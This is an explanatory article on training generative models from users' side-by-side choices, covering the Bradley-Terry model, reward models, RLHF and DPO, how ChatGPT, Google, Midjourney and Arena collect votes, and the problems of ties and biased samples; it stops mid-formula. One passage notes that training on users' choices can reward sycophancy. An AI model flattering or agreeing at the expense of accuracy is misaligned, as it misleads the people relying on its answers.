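# Training generative models on casual users' choices between two outputs

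## What happens after a user picks one of two outputs?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images or other media on request. Developers keep training them after the first release, and some of the training data can come from users. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers to the same question and ask which is better, and image generators do much the same with pictures. This kind of request is a side-by-side prompt. Most people who respond are casual users, who came to the product for their own purposes, are not paid, trained or instructed to judge outputs, and lose little by choosing carelessly.

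Training a model on users' choices takes a few steps and a little mathematics. Most of the mathematics comes from psychology and taste testing and is decades older than chatbots. It rests on one assumption about how people's choices relate to the quality of what they choose.

### From a click to a training record

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The chatbot answers twice, and the answers differ because a language model picks each word partly at random. Answer A is three sentences about blotting, cold water and mild soap. Answer B is a numbered list of eight steps with a warning about bleach. The user reads the first lines of each and taps A before trying the advice.

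The developer stores the choice as a preference pair. In *Users as Annotators*, a paper on learning from such choices, Cai and Li (2025) write each pair as a prompt, two responses and a label that equals 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is. The record doesn't include the user's reason for choosing. The user may have wanted a short answer, had no bleach when one answer called for it, or tapped whichever answer was closer to their thumb.

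Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative on the screen. Both answers may be wrong. Lambert adds that a model can still learn from such a pair if the label correctly marks the less wrong one, because the comparison still shows which way to adjust the model.

### Turning choices into scores

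The usual next step is to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers often start from a copy of the language model itself and replace the part that picks the next word with a part that gives one score. No one supplies the correct score for any answer. There are only choices, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the common rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

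```
P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)
sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))
```

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped logistic curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each output has a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 0.5 gives the higher-scoring output a chance of about 62%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The curve then flattens, and a gap of 4 gives about 98%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same result as scores of −3 and −4.

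Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

```
loss(r) = − average over pairs of  log sigmoid( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )
```

The symbol x is the prompt, y_w is the output the user chose (w for winner), y_l is the one the user rejected, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model scores the short jumper answer one point higher than the long one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the long one a point higher, the loss is 1.31, and the training step makes a larger change to raise the short answer's score relative to the long one's.

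A single click never determines a score, because other people click differently on similar pairs. If 73 users in 100 prefer the short kind of answer, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two kinds' scores is about 1. A wider gap would fit those 73 choices better but the other 27 much worse. The fitted gap therefore measures how reliably people pick one kind of answer over another, not how much better that answer is or how much anybody cares.

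### Changing the model itself

The reward model can score answers that no user has ever seen, so a developer can use it in place of users while the chatbot changes. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective like this:

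```
maximise over π:   average of r(x, y)  −  β · KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )
```

π is the model in training, and π(y|x) is the probability that it produces output y when the prompt is x. The average runs over many prompts and over outputs that π itself generates. π_ref, the reference model, is a frozen copy of the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another; it is zero when the two models behave identically. The number β sets the price of drifting away from the starting point.

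Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training would push the model toward whatever outputs score highest. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and a model trained without the penalty tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact best solution, which is useful both for seeing what RLHF does and for avoiding it:

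```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

The new probability of an answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and divided by Z(x), the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model gave only the short and the long jumper answers, each half the time, and the short one scores a point higher, the best model gives the short one 73% of the time for β = 1 and 88% of the time for β = 0.5.

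Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopelessly expensive. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues propose, gets round this with algebra. Rearranging the solution gives the score in terms of the two models:

```
r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]  +  β log Z(x)
```

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and the Z(x) term is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

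```
loss(π) = − average over pairs of
          log sigmoid( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ]
                     − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

Each ratio shows how much more or less probable an output has become since training began. At the first step both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the predicted chance of the user's choice is 50%. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the prediction rises only to 53%, so training continues to raise the chosen answer's ratio relative to the rejected one's. The effect is strongest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

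DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training, which makes it attractive to anyone with a large log of clicks. It still penalises drift, but implicitly, through the reference model, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). In the original experiments, on language models of up to 6 billion parameters (small by present standards), DPO matched or outperformed RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. Faults in the clicks can affect the final model under either method, because both start from the same preference pairs and assume the Bradley-Terry model.

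### Why comparisons and not marks out of ten

The case for collecting choices instead of scores, even though a score would seem to carry more information, goes back to psychologists who wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which discusses handwriting specimens and children's drawings, starts from the observation that a person who judges the same pair twice may judge it differently the second time. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between two specimens on a scale of excellence, based on the proportion of choices each receives. If people nearly always pick specimen A over specimen B, the two are far apart; if the choices are close to even, they are close together. Looking back on the method in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit "frankly subjective" but thought it a strength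 that the results can be checked for consistency with one another.

Thurstone also noticed why a comparison can be steadier than a rating. An observer in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens and would rate both too high, but the difference between the ratings would hardly change.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest in it to tests of taste, smell and colour, where judging is easier with few samples at a time and tired senses distort the results. Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same formula in 1929 for chess tournaments. Bradley notes that the model gives results very similar to Thurstone's, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one.

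In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, each making five comparisons for each pair of diets. The first taster picked diet 1 once and diets 2 and 3 seven times each. The second picked diet 1 seven times, diet 2 five times and diet 3 three times. The tasters had different preferences, but their pooled counts of 8, 12 and 10 look like near indifference. Thurstone had similarly warned that pooling is safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. A reward model fitted to the pooled clicks of a chatbot's users can hide disagreement in the same way, since the standard version has no input for who is choosing.

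Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced comparisons to modern machine learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asking which showed better behaviour. With 900 such choices, made in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a scoring rule. They say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores. In tests with simulated feedback, training the system to predict comparisons worked much better than training it to predict scores on the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. The argument from human consistency is therefore stronger than the argument that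 comparisons make better training material.

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over an average choice, about as long as a casual user would. That is only partly encouraging, because three seconds is enough to watch a clip of one or two seconds but far too little to check a page of text. In the plain Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the score gap widens. The researchers thought that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is, so they assumed a 10% chance that any given response was random.

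OpenAI extended the method to a general-purpose language model with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them as if they were independent, so the team kept each prompt's pairs in one batch. After RLHF, evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from OpenAI's earlier GPT-3 model with 175 billion. The comparisons account for only part of this result, because the team had first trained the model on answers that the contractors wrote themselves, and that step alone brought a clear improvement.

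### Who is choosing, and between which outputs

The people who judged answers for InstructGPT were paid contractors, not casual users. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 of them after a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. They were also judging answers to other people's questions, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess from the prompt alone what its author wanted.

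Casual users often understand their own questions better than paid annotators do, but their choices are harder to check. The person with the stained jumper knows what the question meant, and a programmer who asks about an obscure library may know more about it than any hired annotator. Cai and Li make this their main argument for using such choices. Their main worry is quality control. A company can give annotators questions with known answers, or repeat a question to test for consistency, but it cannot do this to users who bring their own questions and have no obligation to the company. It also cannot directly observe a user's attentiveness, meaning how far the choices reflect real judgement rather than chance.

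Writing the prompt may not make users better judges of the answers. Lambert lists as an open question whether the same person should do both. Someone who has just stated an opinion may prefer the answer that agrees with it, and training on such choices would then encourage sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy).

Unlike a choice between two outputs, a thumbs-up on a single answer comes with no rejected output, so it gives no preference pair for the Bradley-Terry formula. Training methods for one-sided signals exist (Lambert mentions Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), but a thumbs-up, like any absolute rating, depends on the rater's standards. Some users approve of any passable answer, while others approve only of excellent ones. In a side-by-side choice, the same user compares two answers to the same question.

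It also matters which model wrote the two outputs. Normally both come from the model that the developer is about to train, and practitioners call such pairs "on-policy". A reward model has evidence only about outputs like those in its pairs. If the pairs came from a chatbot that writes differently, the reward model's scores for the new model's answers are less reliable, and training will push the new model toward answers that are scored too high. DPO has a similar problem, because raising the probability of an answer that the model would almost never give does little to improve the answers it usually gives.

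Christiano and colleagues ran the experiment on their game-playing agents, again with simulated feedback. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and none during training, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The evidence for language models is thinner. Lambert says that the need for on-policy pairs "is not well documented", though it is consistent with what large developers do. The reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of training, with new feedback collected along the way. Lambert also uses "on-policy" loosely, to include pairs from closely related models.

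Casual users' choices are attractive to a company with a popular chatbot largely because they can compare outputs from its current model. Every side-by-side prompt can show two such outputs on a question that someone really asked, and when the model changes, new pairs can come from the new version. Pairs bought from an outside firm take weeks to arrive, and the model may have changed by then.

### Training on choices, releasing by them, ranking with them

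In training, each pair changes the model's parameters slightly. A company can also use people's choices to decide which finished model to release. It shows users one output from the current version and one from a candidate, then calculates how often they choose the candidate's output, which is called its win rate. These choices don't change either model's parameters. Lambert notes that whether users' preferences are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the application.

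Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also uses people's choices to rank models publicly. Visitors compare answers from different companies' models. Arena also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but scores each model rather than each output, then ranks the models by score.

People often confuse the use of these choices in training, release decisions and public rankings, but a flaw in the choices has different consequences in each. Suppose users tend to pick the longer answer whether or not it is better. This is a systematic bias, so collecting more choices does not average it out. In training, the bias becomes part of the score that the model is trained to raise, and answers can grow longer with every round. In a release decision, it does harm only if the candidates differ in length, although a company that tests dozens of candidates and keeps the winners will also drift, more slowly, towards long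 answers. In a public ranking, it misleads readers and gives developers who want a higher place a reason to make their models wordier. Users usually cannot tell from the on-screen prompt whether their choice will train a model, help to choose one, or do both.

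## How do products collect these choices?

Some chatbots collect choices by showing users two responses side by side. Midjourney, whose image generator usually offers four pictures per request, also runs a page where subscribers compare images two at a time. Arena and similar sites are built for comparing models. Developers can also treat ordinary actions, such as enlarging one of the four pictures, as choices. Companies tend to explain what they record more clearly than how they use it.

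### Two answers in a chatbot

OpenAI has worded ChatGPT's side-by-side prompt in at least two ways. *Stupid Feature*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier wording that said the choice "will help make ChatGPT better". Another complaint, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes a different one: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." The first wording suggests training, while the second suggests a test of a version that OpenAI might release. Neither identifies which answer comes from which version.

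The two answers can come from different models. Lambert reproduces a prompt with answers from two test versions of ChatGPT, and remarks that they were very close in content, which makes a choice between them noisy. OpenAI doesn't mention the side-by-side prompt in three of its help pages on training and user data: *Data controls in ChatGPT*, *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. It therefore doesn't disclose there whether the two answers usually come from different models, how it selects the users it asks, or whether their choices train a model, help it decide between versions, or both.

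Under its general data policy, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user turns off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting. It does not train on temporary chats while they remain temporary or, by default, on conversations from business, education or healthcare workspaces.

Even if a user has opted out of training, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user gives feedback on it, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A choice between two answers probably counts as feedback too, because OpenAI's side-by-side prompt describes the user as "giving feedback", but the help pages don't confirm this. The version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* dated March 13, 2026 omits this exception to the opt-out, so a user who relied on that version would have had little reason to expect that one tap could make a whole conversation available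 for training.

Google uses a similar prompt in AI Studio, a site where developers try out its models. According to its *Feedback* policy, users occasionally see two responses to their prompt and choose the one they prefer. A related mode, Build Arena, collects comparisons of generated code and apps. Google stores the conversation, any uploaded files, both responses, the vote and technical details such as which model produced each response, which is enough to form a preference pair. Google says it collects this data to understand which outputs users find helpful and to "provide, improve, and develop" its products and machine learning technologies. Training on the votes would fit these purposes, but so would using them only for evaluation. Google doesn't say whether the two responses come from different models, or whether it hides the models' names.

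In November 2025 Google also tried a side-by-side prompt in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* (2025) records wording almost identical to ChatGPT's. For the Gemini chatbot, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes only buttons for rating a response good or bad. Trained reviewers look at the feedback and the attached conversation, and Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

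The documentation for xAI's chatbot Grok likewise covers ratings of single answers. In its *Consumer FAQs*, xAI invites users to rate responses and give reasons. Its privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, allows it to use the ratings to develop its service and for research. The social network X, which also offers Grok, warns that it and xAI may train on a conversation that a user has rated, even if the user opted out of training. X recommends that people who object not give feedback.

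Google says that all feedback in AI Studio is voluntary. OpenAI's data controls have no setting to turn off side-by-side prompts. A forum user who asked for a way to disable them reported deleting the chat whenever a side-by-side prompt appeared.

### Midjourney's grid, ranking page and profiles

Midjourney collects choices in three settings, and people have different reasons for taking part in each. The first is the image grid, where a user describes a picture, receives several small candidates and enlarges whichever looks promising. The user wrote the request and wants to use the result, so they have at least some reason to choose carefully. Lambert says that Midjourney and other image companies use these selections to fine-tune their models with RLHF, but he cites no company document. Midjourney's own statements about improving its algorithms concern choices made on its ranking page, not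 in the image grid.

Midjourney has a page where subscribers compare images made from other people's prompts. When it was preparing version 7, it asked users to pick the more beautiful of two images according to their own taste and to press "skip" if they were unsure. Midjourney warned in its announcement, *V7 Rating Party!*, that the pictures were not representative of the coming release. It had deliberately made them plain, or even bad, so that the system could learn what new things its users wanted. Because users were judging beauty rather than which picture better matched their own request, their votes carry little information about whether an image followed its prompt.

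Midjourney also rewards its top 2,000 raters each day with one extra hour of fast image generation, which they need an active subscription to use, according to its help page *Complete Tasks*. These raters are therefore not quite casual users, although nobody trains them and their instructions, on the older help page *Earn Free Hours*, are essentially to click on the image they like most.

In *Halting free-gpu rewards*, Midjourney said it was suspending the reward because of "extensive automation / abuse". It put the extent at "perhaps as much as 50%", but didn't make clear whether it meant half the raters or half the ratings. The company then tried relying on "altruism and fun" to motivate raters, and later brought the reward back, explaining that ratings improve its algorithms and help to fill its public gallery. A prize for the most active raters gives them a reason to click quickly or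 have a program click for them, and the resulting false choices would go into the same pool as sincere ones.

The third setting is personalisation. Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page from the time of version 6, explains that users create a profile by comparing enough pairs, then apply it by adding a short code to a prompt. They can also borrow someone else's profile or adjust how strongly a profile affects the picture. Midjourney later reduced the number of comparisons needed, and the minimum is now 40 ratings. The company says that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 ratings and that 2,000 will still improve it. Because each profile belongs to one person, it avoids the problem of pooling opposite tastes.

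According to Midjourney's *Using the Website*, a global profile from version 7 also works with version 8.2. Users don't have to start again, but their choices between the older model's pictures can influence what the newer model makes.

### Sites built for comparing models

On Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two models whose names stay hidden until after the vote, and picks one. Hiding the names keeps a company's reputation from influencing the choice. An early version of the interface, which Lambert reproduces, also has a button for a tie. ChatGPT's wording is simply a question about which response the user prefers.

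A developer could also train on Arena's votes, but few of the pairs would be on-policy because the answers usually come from other companies' models.

Music Arena applies the same idea to systems that generate music from a written description. Visitors hear a piece from each of two systems and choose between them, and the site also records listening behaviour and accepts written comments. The listening record can show that someone voted after hearing only a moment of one piece. There is no equally direct way to check whether a chatbot user has read both answers. Researchers have built similar tools for images, such as the Pick-a-Pic web app, and for programming, such as Copilot Arena, which offers two code completions inside the programmer's editor.

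### Turning ordinary actions into pairs

People click on far more things than side-by-side prompts, and developers would like to learn from those clicks too. The image grid is the simplest case. Midjourney's 2023 documentation, which survives in a copy by IvanCampos (2023), describes four buttons under each grid, one to enlarge each picture. Suppose a user enlarges picture A and leaves B, C and D alone. A developer can turn that click into three preference pairs, with A as the winner over each of the others. Alternatively, the developer can extend the Bradley-Terry model from two options to four:

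```
P(A chosen from A, B, C, D) = e^(r_A) / ( e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D) )
```

With only two options, this is the same formula as before. If all four pictures have equal scores, it gives A a 25% chance of being chosen. In three separate comparisons between equally good pictures, A would win all three only 12.5% of the time. The figures differ because the three pairs, like those from a single InstructGPT ranking, are not independent. If the user's finger slipped, all three labels are wrong. With enough clicks, both methods can still find the right scores if the model's assumptions hold, but a developer who counts pairs instead of clicks will overestimate how much data there is.

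A larger assumption is that enlarging a picture means preferring it. People also enlarge pictures to check whether the hands look right, or because they want to use two of the four, in which case the log would record two winners but not which was better. The conversion also treats B, C and D as rejected, although the user may have stopped looking after finding A acceptable.

Midjourney's newer personalisation page relies on a similar conversion. Instead of comparing two images at a time, users now scroll through a list and click on some of the images. Midjourney's *Personalization and Web Updates* describes this as faster, more accurate and a relief for people who felt anxious about choosing between two images. The clicks identify winners but no explicit losers, so if Midjourney wants pairs, it has to decide which unclicked images the user saw and passed over. The same problem arises with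 "likes", which the first version of personalisation used alongside ratings, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*.

Regenerating an answer is harder still to interpret. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a birthday message, presses the button for another attempt and then carries on with the conversation. Some people regenerate because they want several ideas, and some carry on after the second attempt because they have given up on getting a better one. The natural way to record the two messages as a pair, with the second as the winner and the first as the loser, assumes instead that the user was unhappy with the first and happy with the second.

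In a reply to the *Stupid Feature* complaint, a user describes asking ChatGPT to choose between options and getting two responses with different recommendations. The user couldn't decide between them, so they refreshed the page and regenerated the answer to avoid choosing. A rule that converts regenerations into preference pairs would wrongly count this as a rejection of an answer. OpenAI doesn't disclose in its three help pages whether it uses such a rule.

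Developers can even try to infer quality from what people write next. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) judged a deployed social chatbot's messages by signals such as the length and sentiment of the user's reply. This requires no extra effort from users, though it assumes that a good message draws a long or cheerful response. That assumption may be reasonable for small talk, but someone who has just learned how to clean a jumper may only reply "thanks", or leave without replying.

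### Who doesn't answer

Every method leaves some people out, and the log usually contains no evidence of what they would have chosen. ChatGPT's default rules exclude whole groups from training, including people who use it through a company or university workspace. Google requires users to sign in before they can rate a Gemini response. On AI Studio, it asks people not to submit feedback on conversations that contain sensitive, confidential or personal information. This advice is sensible, but people who follow it will withhold choices about medical worries, legal disputes and money, where a poor answer can do the most harm.

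Others are eligible but ignore the prompt, delete the chat, or see no point in choosing between two similar answers. Screen layout can also discourage people from choosing. In the forum post *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, a user complains that ChatGPT squeezed both answers into narrow panes on a tablet and cut off the edges, so each line required sideways scrolling. These complaints don't show how common the problems are, but each describes someone who had an opinion about the answers and a reason not to give it.

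Missing choices matter most when people with different preferences respond at different rates. Suppose 1,000 users see a short answer next to a detailed one, and 600 prefer the short one. If 10% of those 600 and 30% of the other 400 respond, the log will contain 60 votes for the short answer and 120 for the detailed one. A reward model fitted to these votes would score the detailed answer about 0.7 points higher, although most users preferred the short one. This bias is also systematic, so a million users would produce the same two-to-one split.

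Products cannot collect choices from people who have stopped using them. If some users leave because the answers are too long, the choices of those who stay may make long answers look more popular than they are. Midjourney's ranking page also has a selection problem, because it attracts subscribers with the time and patience to compare pictures they did not ask for.

The design of feedback tools also affects who responds and what they think they are responding to. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, studied such tools with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative features and found that 32, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and six eBay features, let users give feedback. Then 24 eBay specialists, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products from a selection of 12 against 11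 criteria, such as how easy the feedback tool was to find. Finally, 13 eBay users tried the researchers' prototype while imagining, for example, that an eBay feature had given them a biased or inaccurate result.

eBay funded the study, employs two of its four authors, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information, although researchers from outside eBay ran the user tests. The feedback tools studied were mostly thumbs ratings, lists of preset reasons and comment boxes, not side-by-side comparisons. Because the study had only 13 users, its findings are better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

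Some of the problems would keep people from giving any feedback. Several products hid the feedback buttons in a menu, or showed them only when the user hovered over an answer or held a finger on it. In the user tests, some people overlooked thumb icons placed over an image. Most products requested negative feedback, but requests for positive feedback were rarer or less detailed.

Labels are also of limited use to a developer if the people who supplied them were answering different questions. Even when a feature had produced only one item, the participants disagreed about whether the thumbs referred to that item or to the whole feature. Some who had a serious problem to report, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs because they saw them as a simple vote. The preset reasons included obscure phrases such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and the specialists found it hard to tell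 "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined also failed to explain who would see the feedback or whether it would train a model. Privacy notices, where they existed, usually appeared only after the user had clicked a thumb, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote by then. The researchers recommend visible thumbs, six to eight optional reasons, a comment box and a short period in which users can withdraw their feedback. They advise against requiring the details, because users who think they must explain their vote may close the form without sending even the thumb.

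## What does a forced choice between two outputs leave out?

A preference pair records which output a user chose, but not why they chose it or how good they thought either output was. The stored label is the same whether the user thought both outputs were useless, both were fine, or one was far better than the other.

### How much one label can carry

A forced choice between two outputs has only two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information, whether the outputs are two words or two essays. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

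Most labels carry much less. Suppose a developer doesn't know which of two outputs users generally prefer, and p is the chance that a random user picks the more popular one. One label then gives the developer this much information about which output is more popular:

```
information in bits = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

If everyone picks the same output, the label carries one bit of information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a score gap of 2, users pick the more popular output about 88% of the time and the label carries 0.47 bits. A gap of 1 gives 0.16 bits and a gap of 0.5 gives 0.04. For two nearly identical answers with a gap of 0.1, users pick the more popular one 52.5% of the time and a label carries less than 0.002 bits. The developer would need more than 500 such labels to learn as much as from one label when users are unanimous.

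A forced choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit of information. Four buttons can convey up to two bits and a six-point scale about 2.6, but only if people use the extra options to express real differences.

### When both answers are wrong

Suppose the owner of the stained wool jumper gets two bad answers. Answer A recommends boiling water, which would shrink the wool, and answer B recommends chlorine bleach, which would dissolve it. The user picks A. If both answers started with a score of 0, training might raise A's score to 0.5 and lower B's to −0.5.

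Suppose also that the chatbot originally gave A 45% of the time, B 45% of the time and a correct answer the other 10%, and that the correct answer's score stays at 0. With β = 1, the best solution to the RLHF objective gives A 67% of the time, B 24% and the correct answer 9%. The label may well be accurate, since a shrunken jumper is arguably better than a dissolved one. But while the chatbot recommends bleach less often, it recommends boiling water far more often and gives the correct answer slightly less often.

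The developer would have learned of the problem from a "both are bad" vote, but the plain Bradley-Terry model couldn't use that vote because it uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. To train on this information, the developer would have to compare the bad answers with a better one or use a method that accepts judgments of single answers.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

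Suppose 100 users compare two acceptable answers. Sixty slightly prefer A, which gives them 1 more point of satisfaction than B on a ten-point scale. The other 40 strongly prefer B, which gives them 5 more points than A. If everyone picks their own favourite, A wins by 60 votes to 40, and its fitted score is about 0.4 higher than B's. Yet giving everyone A instead of B would add 60 points of satisfaction for the first group and take away 200 from the second. Training can also make a model give the majority's choice almost every time, even when the majority is modest. If the original model gave each answer half the time, RLHF with β = 0.1 would make it give A 98% of the time.

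This result depends on people with mild preferences choosing consistently. Suppose instead that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a gap of 0.5 for the mild preference and 3 for the strong one. Then 62% of the people with the mild preference pick A, 95% of those with the strong preference pick B, and B wins with about 61 votes. Thurstone's idea that distance can be inferred from inconsistency works here, because the people who care less cancel out more of one another's votes. It fails when people choose consistently despite hardly caring, for example by always tapping the shorter answer.

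Asking users how strongly they feel creates a different problem, because people don't mean the same thing by "much better". Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens on a four-point scale with no neutral option. One participant called a screen "much better" about once, and another did so about 562 times. Strong choices matched the majority 77.7% of the time and weak ones 66.9%, so the strength labels did carry some information. But a developer who gave strong choices more weight would also give more influence to people who choose "much better" more often. Adding up satisfaction across users, as in the example above, has the same problem.

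### How often people decline to choose

Arena lets voters choose "tie" or "both are bad" instead of a winner, so its data gives some idea of how much a forced choice leaves out. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0%, so voters declined to pick a winner more than a third of the time.

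The shares of ties and "both are bad" votes vary between datasets. In a subset of 7,738 Arena votes that *DIAL* (2026) used to test AI judges, 10.5% were ties and 19.3% were "both are bad". *TODO* (2024), which proposes a way to train on three-way labels, reports a tie rate of 29.4% for one released Arena dataset, probably counting "both are bad" votes as ties. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran a smaller comparison site for four days, online and at a machine-learning conference, and discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. Of the 1,291 votes it counted, 12% were ties and 10% were "both are bad". People use these sites to compare models, so the shares among casual users of a chatbot could be higher or lower.

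Two versions of the same chatbot are usually more alike than two random models on Arena. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties, against 35% between unrelated models. Both figures appear to include "both are bad" votes. A company that forces its users to choose between versions may therefore lose more ties and "both are bad" verdicts than Arena's averages suggest. When voters did choose between versions, however, their choices were more one-sided than the models' Bradley-Terry scores predicted, as if the score gap were 1.37 times as large. Bakshi and colleagues attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ.

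A tie can also depend on the question. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) used a language model to rate the questions in 3,000 Arena comparisons, and found that ties were about 1.4 times as likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones. If somebody asks for the capital of France, both models will probably get it right, so a tie is weak evidence of how they compare on harder questions.

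Analysts often drop ties before they calculate win rates, which makes the results look more decisive. If 30 people choose A, 20 choose B and 50 call a tie, A's win rate is 60% without the ties but 55% if each tie counts as half a win for each model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Arena were concentrated among closely matched models. Dropping ties exaggerates how easily voters can tell models apart, especially when the difference is small.

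### The case for forcing a choice

Even so, one good reason to make people choose is that the meaning of a comparison changes less over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among repeat voters, identified by a code based on their network address. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters had become harder to please but had not changed their minds about which model was better. A developer who pools "both are bad" votes from different years would be mixing votes cast by different standards.

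Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, uses forced choices for a similar reason. If an experimenter plays a faint tone and asks whether listeners heard it, cautious listeners answer "no" more often than bold ones with equally good hearing. If the experimenter plays the tone in one of two intervals and asks which one, caution matters much less. Listeners who feel they are guessing often do better than chance, which a "not sure" button would hide. The parallel with chatbots is imperfect, because one of the intervals did contain the tone, whereas neither of a chatbot's two answers has to be better.

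Survey researchers face a related question about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. The option spares people without an opinion from inventing one, but it also lets people who have one skip the effort of working it out. Skipping that effort is a form of satisficing, which means settling for an answer that is good enough to get past the question.

The same concern influenced the design of HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of comparisons by paid annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out an "equally good" option to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder at small differences. The annotators also rated the helpfulness of each answer separately on a five-point scale. When two answers had the same rating, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Some people who would press a tie button may likewise have a preference they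 could find with a little more effort.

A chatbot also needs one answer to continue the conversation from. According to LMArena (2025), the winning answer on Arena becomes part of the history given to the next two models. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the answer from its own side, so the two continue from different conversations.

With enough data, forced choices can show that users see two kinds of answer as equal. If indifferent users pick at random, their choices split about evenly. But an even split looks the same whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. And if indifferent users tend to pick the first answer on the screen, the scores may reflect that habit.

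### Formulas with room for a tie

The Bradley-Terry model can be extended to allow ties. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one extension in 1967, arguing that a model without ties is "not making full use of the information contained in the no-preference class". Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the idea behind it: judges have a threshold of perception, and call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below it. In terms of scores:

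```
P(A chosen) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B − α)
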